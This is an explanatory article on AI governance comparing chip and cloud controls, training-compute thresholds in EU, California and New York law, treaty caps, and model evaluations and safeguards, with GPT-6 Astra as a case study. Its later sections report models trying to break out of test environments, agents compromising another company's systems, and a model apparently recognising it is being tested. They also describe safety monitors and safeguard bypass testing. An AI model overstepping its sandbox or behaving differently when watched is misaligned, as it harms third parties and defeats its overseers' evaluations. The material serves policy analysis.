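# Compute-focused and model-focused interventions in AI governance

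## What compute-focused and model-focused interventions are

Compute-focused and model-focused interventions are two ways for a government to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). A compute-focused intervention, which some authors call substrate-focused, changes who can obtain or use chips, data centres or cloud computing, on what terms, or how that use is monitored. For example, the United States requires firms to get a licence before exporting advanced AI chips to certain countries. A model-focused intervention depends on what a particular AI model can do or tends to do, or it changes the model, its safeguards or access to it. An example is testing whether a new chatbot can help with a biological weapon, and delaying its release if it can.

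In AI governance, "compute" means both the hardware that AI runs on and the amount of calculation the hardware performs. A government can use compute-focused and model-focused interventions at once, so it usually has to decide where to put additional money, staff or political effort. That decision requires some knowledge of how AI systems are developed.

### From chips to use

An AI data centre holds thousands of specialised chips, linked closely enough to work on a single calculation. A developer either owns such a centre or rents time in someone else's. Renting gives the customer remote access, which means using the chips without taking possession of them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name data and algorithms as the other technical inputs to AI, alongside computing power, and point out that all three depend on skilled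 people.

Once the developer has these, it starts a training run. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the chips repeatedly feed data through the function, measure the error in its output and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. The first stage, pre-training, uses a huge and varied body of text or images and has traditionally taken most of the computation. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower data and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a person or a program scores them. They build some of the model's safeguards in these later stages, by training it to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards are separate from the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers.

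Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. Developers deploy models, or make them available to other people, in two very different ways. Many leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model's answers. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Some of a model's ability can also spread without the weights through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

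Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, the figure in the American laws described below. Ten thousand such chips at full speed would need 116 days.

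Training compute is the computation used to produce a model's weights, and inference compute is the computation used to run the model afterwards. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and the same article estimates that inference can eventually exceed training by several orders of magnitude. Developers have also found that a model often does better when it computes for longer before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this practice as widespread. A model's capability (what it can do when someone tries to get it to) therefore depends partly on how much compute is available to the user. Its behaviour (what it does in use) depends on its capability, training and safeguards.

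### What each measure acts on

One way to classify a measure is by what an official must know to apply it. A licensing officer deciding on a shipment needs to know the chip, the buyer and the destination, but doesn't need to know about any model the buyer plans to train. A tester who checks whether a model can find flaws in software needs the model itself, and can test it without knowing which chips produced it.

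| Measure | What it acts on | How it works | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licence | Sale and shipment of chips | The seller needs government permission to send specified chips to specified buyers or countries | Compute-focused |
| Cloud customer check | Remote access to chips | The cloud provider establishes who is renting large amounts of computing, and can report or refuse the customer | Compute-focused |
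| Chip location check | Chips after their sale | The chip returns evidence of where it is, so that the seller or a government can notice smuggling | Compute-focused |
| Capability evaluation | Knowledge about one model | Testers try to get the model to perform dangerous tasks and record how far it gets | Model-focused |
| Safeguard | One model's behaviour | The developer trains the model to refuse, or screens requests and answers | Model-focused |
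| Release condition | Access to a new model | The developer may release the model only after testing it, only to vetted users, or only without its weights | Model-focused |
| Withdrawal order | Access to a model already in use | An authority orders the developer to stop offering the model | Model-focused |

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines model-level governance as measures "informed by an AI model's capability profile". This includes evaluations, guardrails and access controls on weights, but excludes export controls on chips. It also excludes whistleblower protection, which acts on the organisation that builds the model. Rules that act on organisations in this way are neither compute-focused nor model-focused, and they need separate treatment.

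Both compute-focused and model-focused interventions can happen during or after training. For example, a cloud provider that cuts off a customer for running a stolen model is restricting compute long after training ended, while a developer that tests a half-trained model is taking a model-focused step.

The measures in the table also differ in how far governments have adopted them. Export licences are established practice, and Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some members of Congress wanted stricter controls that month. Some people advocate checks on cloud customers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a proposal for a know-your-customer scheme, a term from banking, where banks must establish who their clients are. A withdrawal order is effective only for a model that its developer hosts,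 because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Compute thresholds

Compute thresholds fit neither half of the table. A threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first one, and President Trump revoked the order after taking office. Of the laws that followed, the European Union's and California's are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

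Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" counts as a model with systemic risk. The Act currently presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). The article has applied since 2 August 2025 (EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, *Article 51*). Its purpose is to capture the most advanced models of the day, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). A lower threshold, which a compliance briefing by Tech Jack Solutions puts at 10²³ FLOP, determines whether a model counts as general-purpose.

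In Europe, the 10²⁵ compute threshold sets a starting assumption about how a model is classified, which can be overturned by evidence of its capabilities. A developer above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

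California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. In ordinary usage, "frontier" means the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date, but the statute uses a fixed amount of training compute. A foundation model above the threshold meets the definition even if it proves harmless. The definition may change, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 1 January 2027.

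Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it deploys one and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and addressing catastrophic risk and securing unreleased weights. The law has been in force since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

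New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out different from California's law but ended up close to it. The earlier bill, on the New York State Senate's site, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, as well as models that a developer had made by distillation. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the cost test and the distillation clause. It therefore doesn't cover a small model distilled from a frontier model unless the small model's own training exceeds the threshold. The legislature also replaced a compute-based definition of a "large" developer with the $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

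New York did tighten the rules on timing and registration. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and going without one can cost it $1,000 a day. A pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

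These provisions use compute to identify which developers and models the authorities should look at, but the resulting duties concern tests, safeguards, weights, incidents and company procedure. None of them limits how many chips anyone may buy or how large a training run may be. A compute threshold is therefore a hybrid of compute-focused and model-focused intervention. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as a filter that triggers further scrutiny and needs regular updating.

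Compute is appealing as a filter partly because developers have to plan their chips in advance, before there is a model to evaluate. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to recitals in the EU AI Act under which providers are expected to know before training ends that they will cross the compute threshold. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations.

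Definitions of training compute differ in what they include. The law-journal article counts only the final pre-training run and notes that no agreed standard exists. The EU adds fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California and New York add fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. These differences mattered little when pre-training used far more compute than everything else, but Goemans and colleagues report that post-training has become increasingly resource-intensive since late 2024. None of the three laws counts the inference compute that customers later use. How well any of these totals tracks capability is a separate empirical question.

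Threshold laws are hybrids, so they are easy to count twice in a debate about compute and models. If a risk assessment under SB 53 leads a developer to fix a dangerous model before release, the assessment and the fix are model-focused measures, and compute only determined who had to carry them out. If a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, that would show that training compute is a poor measure of danger, but it would be very weak evidence about whether export licences work.

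### The terms of a fair comparison

The claim "chip controls outperform evaluations" is too vague to be true or false. It would need to specify at least a harm, a set of actors, a time span and a cost.

The Californian statute's definition of "catastrophic risk" is a usable starting point for describing the harm. It covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition is still too broad for some purposes, because a measure that works against one of these routes to harm may do nothing about another.

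The actor an intervention targets matters just as much. An amateur who seeks help with a pathogen from a commercial chatbot buys no export-controlled chips, so a licence rule does not affect that attempt, though a refusal by the chatbot might stop it. A state that trains its own model in its own data centres is not constrained by refusals built into other developers' models. Comparing chip controls on states with safeguards against misuse by amateurs therefore compares responses to two different problems.

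The ranking of two interventions can change depending on the period considered. An export ban takes effect gradually, because buyers can keep using the chips they already own and are affected only when they need to expand or replace them. A safeguard on a model can work from the day of release, but it covers only that model, and users may move to another within months. Someone who looks only at the first year will therefore tend to favour the safeguard.

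Any comparison of interventions has to count the harm they do to bystanders. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls can threaten personal privacy, leak commercially sensitive information and concentrate power. Release conditions can delay useful products, and safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests. Comparisons are also more useful between measures of similar strictness. If a near-total chip embargo achieves more than a duty to publish test results, the most likely reason is that the embargo is far stricter.

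Interventions also differ in their aims. Sastry and colleagues list changing the overall pace of AI progress separately from redistributing AI development between countries, and safety work on an existing model has a different aim from both. What it means for one intervention to outperform another depends on the aim.

If the aim is to slow every developer, the relevant measure is how much later any of them reaches a given capability. Limiting the worldwide supply of chips could in principle cause such a delay. A condition on releasing a model may delay only the public's access, since the developer can keep training and using the model internally.

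If the aim is to slow one rival, success depends on the gap between the rival and the leader. A measure that delays both by six months slows everyone but leaves that gap unchanged. Export licences are the obvious tool, but a leader could instead use model-focused measures, such as protecting its weights from theft or restricting the access that a rival would need for distillation.

An intervention makes a given model safer if that model does less harm when the same people use it. Compute controls do not change the model's weights. At most, they limit how many copies someone can run and for how long, which matters for a large automated cyberattack but hardly at all for a single dangerous answer.

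## The case for acting on compute first

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the fullest case for starting with compute. It argues that the most capable general-purpose models need enormous amounts of computation, so anyone who controls the computation has some control over who builds them. It also argues that governments can monitor and restrict chips more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. The paper does not present compute as a complete answer, and it leaves specialised models that need little compute to other kinds of regulation.

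### Acting before a model exists

Regulators usually deal with a dangerous product late, by banning its sale or holding the manufacturer liable. Sastry and colleagues expect AI to need such rules too, but think they would fail against the most severe risks. One copy of a large model runs on perhaps a few dozen chips, so an authority is unlikely to find every copy once the weights have leaked. Even one copy could be enough to design a pathogen, and other people could then spread the design without the model. A model could also do damage before its release, while only its developer is using it.

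These points support intervening during development, but not specifically through compute. A law could require tests halfway through training, for example. But that law would only work on developers who announce themselves, and a government also needs a way to notice those who don't. It can do that by tracking something every developer must obtain, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates precursor chemicals as well as weapons. The remaining question is which input is easiest to track.

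### The four properties

Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, on four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

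Large amounts of compute are detectable because they take up space and use power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws more than 25 megawatts (MW) before counting networking and cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and they need permits and power connections. Their cooling equipment is visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit its machines into about 2,000 square metres, but it gives off about 10 MW of heat, typically through rows of cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. Datasets, algorithms and weights are harder to detect because they are files, and a drive that holds them looks like any other drive.

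Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can keep everyone else from using it, including paying customers, by disconnecting the network or the power. They are also rivalrous, because nobody else can use the capacity that one customer's training run occupies. Once information is public, it is neither. Withdrawing a published algorithm doesn't remove the existing copies, and Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption method. Datasets and weights are easier to withhold as long as their owners keep them secret, which is presumably why they get a middling rating.

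Compute is easier to quantify than models or talent. Officials can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so they can work out how large a training run a cluster could complete. Anyone with a model's file can count its weights, but finding out whether the model can help with a pathogen requires testing it. Talent is harder still to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a state may track researchers.

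The supply chain for AI chips is unusually narrow. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia designs over 90% of data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a similar supply chain in 2026, and add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The lithography machines took decades to develop, so a country that loses access to them cannot quickly replace them. Data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so controls on them can exclude phones and laptops.

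Trained models also score high on concentration, because only tens of organisations work at the frontier. A government can deal with those organisations directly, which is the best argument in the table for acting on models, but the argument holds only until someone publishes or steals the weights.

### A training run and the file it produces

A worked example illustrates the difference in scale. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the Californian threshold, and wants to finish in 100 days. Assume each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run needs about 145,000 chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or just under 1.3 kilowatts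 per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which covers some of the networking and cooling, the site needs about 200 megawatts.

Suppose the resulting model has 2.8 trillion weights, each stored in four bits. The file would take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive and could be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about three hours. Storing each weight in eight or 16 bits instead would double or quadruple the file's size.

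The developer can use a smaller site by training for longer. The same run would need about 40,000 chips and 55 MW if it lasted a year. It would have to last five and a half years to stay under 10 MW, the level below which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite detection to become unreliable. More efficient chips would lower these figures, as would dividing the run between several sites. But copying the weights requires no factory, power station or licence.

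Satellite images can show that a 200 MW site exists, but most data centres also do ordinary computing, so officials would still need information from the operator to know whether the site was training a model.

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model on scarce chips to enriching uranium, which inspectors have tracked for decades with some success. But a thief who steals a model's weights can skip the expensive training, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs enriched uranium to make much use of it. A government that relies on compute controls therefore still has to make sure that developers protect their weights, which is a model-focused measure.

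### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues propose three uses for control over compute, though they disagree among themselves about which of the specific measures would be desirable.

Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and roughly how far they could get. Public information provides some of this knowledge. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A government could learn more by requiring cloud companies to report very large computing jobs, or by joining an international registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identifier and records every sale. Operators can also learn something about a job without reading the customer's data. A cluster that serves a chatbot constantly exchanges traffic with the internet, while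 one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. This knowledge could also reduce rivalry between states. During the Cold War, American overestimates of Soviet missile numbers created political pressure to build more missiles.

Allocation means changing who gets compute. Export controls withhold it from certain countries, while subsidies can direct it to universities, poorer countries or work on defensive technology. Several states could also pool their chips in a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

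Allocating compute could even change the pace of the whole field. A quota on yearly chip production would limit supply, but it would raise prices and give the government no say over who got the chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore also consider a compute reserve, similar to a national petroleum reserve. A public authority would buy most new AI chips at the market price, then sell or rent them out faster or slower depending on how well safety work was keeping up. Sastry and colleagues add that societies rarely entrust policymakers with the pace of an entire technical field.

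Enforcement could be built into the chips themselves. A chip could communicate at full speed only within a small approved group, so that people couldn't combine thousands of them for one run. It could also require a digital licence that a regulator renews periodically, and stop working when the licence lapses. For the riskiest runs, several parties could each hold a key, as with nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person. Such hardware has not been proven feasible, but a cloud company can already refuse service without it.

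### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare companies that provide compute to banks, which identify customers, keep records and hold up suspicious transactions on the state's behalf. They give these companies four roles:

- As securers, they guard the buildings, hardware and networks on which customers keep their weights.
- As record keepers, they retain information about who used how much computing, much of which they already collect for billing.
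- As verifiers, they check who a customer is and whether its activity matches what it has reported.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

If a developer claims to have trained several small models, none of them large enough to report, its cloud provider can check that claim against its own records of chips, hours and network traffic, and flag a job that looks like one large run. A regulator could also forbid providers to start a very large job until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Controls through the provider are more precise than an export licence, because the provider can restrict a single customer or job and lift the restriction later.

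Some roles are more practical than others. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and cutting off an account as highly feasible with the tools of 2024, and think providers could probably use those tools to recognise large training runs and estimate their size. They judge the usual security sufficient against opportunistic attackers but not against well-resourced experts. A provider cannot check what data went into a model, or shut down a specific dangerous model, unless it looks at the customer's code and data.

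A compute provider can enforce a rule against unannounced runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from its own records, but it needs evidence about the model to enforce a rule against deploying one that has failed a safety test. Heim and colleagues therefore describe their scheme as a complement to rules on AI developers. They would also apply it to companies that own their data centres, since the largest developers could otherwise escape it by not being any provider's customers. Customers could still divide a job among providers or move to a country with laxer rules, so the scheme depends on common reporting standards and on agreement between governments.

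### An international cap on training

The most demanding version of the case is that governments should stop large training runs altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and believe that building it with anything like current methods could lead to human extinction. They want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

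One argument for capping training is that nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, so the limit should be conservative and take effect before a dangerous model exists. Once one existed, running it could be enough to cause a catastrophe, so governments would also have to control inference, which is more invasive.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, which trigger legal duties rather than a ban. Two open-weight models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much compute, respectively, as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models.

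To verify compliance, the signatories would first locate existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory declarations, electricity data, whistleblowers, inspections and their intelligence agencies. They would track new chips from the few factories that make them. They would also gather chips into monitored sites, where inspectors would initially have continuous physical access and would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside these sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the speed assumed in the worked example, would take about five years to reach the cap.

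Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI more capable at a given scale of training. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a training run at the cap could match the capability of one that originally needed about 80 times as much compute. The research ban acts on neither chips nor trained models. By including it for this reason, they in effect concede that a compute cap alone would not limit capabilities for long.

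Countries outside the treaty would face export controls and sanctions, and members could even disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. The paper accepts that the plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create openings for authoritarian abuse. It also accepts that the political will for the plan doesn't exist, and suggests starting with transparency measures.

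Proposed compute caps differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a limit. Scher and colleagues set it at 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and both Miotti and colleagues and Anthony Aguirre at 10²⁷. The run in the worked example would far exceed the two lower caps but use only half of what the highest allows, although the proposals with the highest cap also limit how fast a cluster may calculate. Aguirre's proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), includes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and AI hardware would report directly to it how much computation it performs. The agency would agree limits with its members, and the members would restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that didn't join.

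A low cap leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 1,000 is harder to identify because it needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and nearly 80 years to reach 10²⁷. Tracking new chips keeps the number in hidden sites from growing, but it does not find the chips already there.

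### Costs and guardrails

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute controls could go wrong. Most of modern life involves computing, so broad monitoring could expose people's private information and companies' trade secrets. A regulator's records of every large training run would attract spies, and a leak could help rivals catch up.

Regulating compute also has economic costs. Computing has contributed so much to growth partly because people rarely need permission to use it. Even a threshold that now applies only to the largest customers could eventually cover much of the AI industry as usage rises.

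The paper also warns that controlling compute could concentrate power. An authority that decides who gets chips, or can switch them off remotely, could use that power to suppress dissent, and large companies might try to capture the authority for their own ends. A remote switch would also give hackers a target.

They propose five guardrails:

- Governments should leave consumer hardware and small-scale AI computing alone.
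- Monitoring should reveal as little as possible, ideally only whether a computation complied with the rules.
- Compute controls should be reserved for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards.
- Regulators should review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- The law should limit what regulators may demand, and should provide safeguards such as judicial review and protection for whistleblowers.

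The exemption for small-scale computing conflicts with the strictest treaty proposal. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost at least $100 million, far more than a university laboratory or a start-up could spend. The treaty's limit of 16 chips would affect a cluster that a university department might own. This conflict is hard to avoid, because if algorithms keep improving, dangerous capabilities will eventually be achievable on exempt hardware. Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting research on algorithms. Sastry and colleagues suggest instead that compute controls may only delay the spread of a capability, and that governments should use the delay to build defences, using the more powerful compute they can still govern.

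## The case for acting on models first

People who would start with models think training compute is too indirect a guide to harm. In their view, the risk depends on what a model can do, what it tends to do and who can access it. Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in all of these respects, so a regulator can't learn much about the danger from the FLOP total alone.

Access is the easiest of these to separate from compute. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had two new products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They were built on the same underlying model, so a compute threshold would apply equally to both. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 has some of these safeguards removed. In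 Anthropic's tests of skills such as writing attack code, Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 did about as well as it.

A model's tendencies can also improve while its abilities grow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which models were given extremely hard hacking exercises and could try to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed the test after its agents had compromised another company's systems during a similar exercise. The result comes from the developer's own test, though, and Astra may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In simulated coding work, its written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of cases, compared with 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

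Capabilities don't all rise together either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, includes results from the security firm Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But when OpenAI asked the models to predict which altered virus shells would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529. No one could have predicted from Astra's compute that its hacking would improve so much more than its ability to make these predictions about viruses.

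The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a general version of this argument in 2024. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she holds that risk does not rise steadily with training compute and that the relationship between the two keeps changing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) replies that she neglects the role thresholds can and should play in regulation. This is a fair defence of using thresholds as a filter, but the final judgement would still rest on evidence about the model, as the model-first side wants.

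### Targeting one capability

Probably the strongest reason to act on models is that a safeguard can in principle block a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone, whereas a limit on training affects everything the resulting model would have done, including translation and medical research.

Computer security is a hard test of the argument, because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques. A defender who finds a flaw may need to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, to check that it matters. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed such work under its default safeguards and under Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits with the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. With Daybreak Blue, it also completed all the requests to find, analyse and patch flaws, but it fully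 completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests outside the setting's intended scope. A developer can therefore set different limits for different users of the same weights, which a chip licence cannot do.

Model safeguards still allow some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra's biology safeguards with requests it had sorted into harmful and harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 66.2% of the harmful requests but allowed 99% of the harmless ones, so Astra's stricter safeguards also blocked more legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a similar warning from OpenAI about false alarms, which can interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

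Developers can correct some of these errors later. Anthropic made Fable 5's safeguards cautious at launch, accepting that they would divert some legitimate science and security work. In the model's successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic still blocked the same risky exchanges but allowed some searching for software flaws.

### Existing models and the people who know them

Limits on training compute don't restrict models that already exist, some of which are very capable. Even the strict treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using them. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, to a small group of customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of those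 flaws, 588 were previously unknown. A training cap adopted the day after the release would not have stopped anyone from running GPT-6 Cyber. Governments could restrict the chips that run such a model, but they would need to know which model was dangerous.

The developer is usually best placed to find that out. It can test versions that the public never sees, including ones without trained refusals. It can also read the model's chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers, and look for warning signs in its internal calculations. The UK government's AI Security Institute had only limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well overseers can monitor Astra while it carries out tasks.

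The developer knows more about the model than outsiders do, but it also profits from releasing it, which creates a conflict of interest. Outside testing partly addresses this. Astra's outside testers included Irregular, SecureBio, the AI Security Institute and four private firms that tried to bypass the safeguards.

### From threat model to withdrawal

Model-focused governance usually follows a sequence: threat model, capability evaluation, threshold, safeguards, staged release, monitoring and, if necessary, withdrawal. Astra's ability to help with cyberattacks shows how the steps fit together. The details below come from OpenAI's system card unless another source is named.

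A threat model describes who might cause harm and how an AI model would help them. OpenAI considered both that a malicious customer could use Astra for a serious cyberattack and that Astra could carry one out without being asked. It examined three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asked whether Astra would reduce the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It looked at whole campaigns because a customer can divide an attack into steps that seem harmless on their own and spread them across several accounts.

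The evaluations then measured the relevant skills. One benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and checks how close the model gets to taking control of the program. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

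OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this version lacked some protections, and Astra then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It gained privileged access to the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI treats all such results as lower bounds, since somebody with better tools or more time might get more out of the model.

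A threshold turns the test results into a decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

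In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met it. That conclusion still required judgement. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. But OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra defeat two hardened products, and the company chose the more cautious reading. OpenAI rated Astra one level lower, at "High", for biology and chemistry, and below High for the ability to improve AI itself, and each rating brings its own safeguards.

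Astra's Critical rating called for safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI encrypted the stored copies of the model and made it pass behavioural tests before staff could use it widely. The company also delayed parts of Astra's development. OpenAI reports that it had already paused some training for two weeks after the July incident, and that it did not restart a large run until 28 August.

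To guard against malicious customers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse disallowed requests and added several checks outside the model. A fast program sorts messages by topic and sends suspicious ones to a slower model, which decides whether to block the answer. In some higher-risk settings, another program monitors Astra's internal activity and can pause an answer midway. Customers whom OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses more requests.

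Staged release gives defenders a head start. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September with its full safeguards. It limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow for vetted defenders. In April, Anthropic had given its first model of this class only to selected defenders and providers of critical software, and said a general release would have to wait for strong enough safeguards. The head start only helps if defenders fix security flaws before others get comparable models.

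OpenAI continues to monitor Astra after release. As Astra works, a monitoring system reads its reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if Astra seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI separately checks for misuse by customers and can restrict or ban their accounts. However, Astra can do something harmful before the system reacts, and some customers connect through an interface in which the system cannot link separate requests or stop a task automatically.

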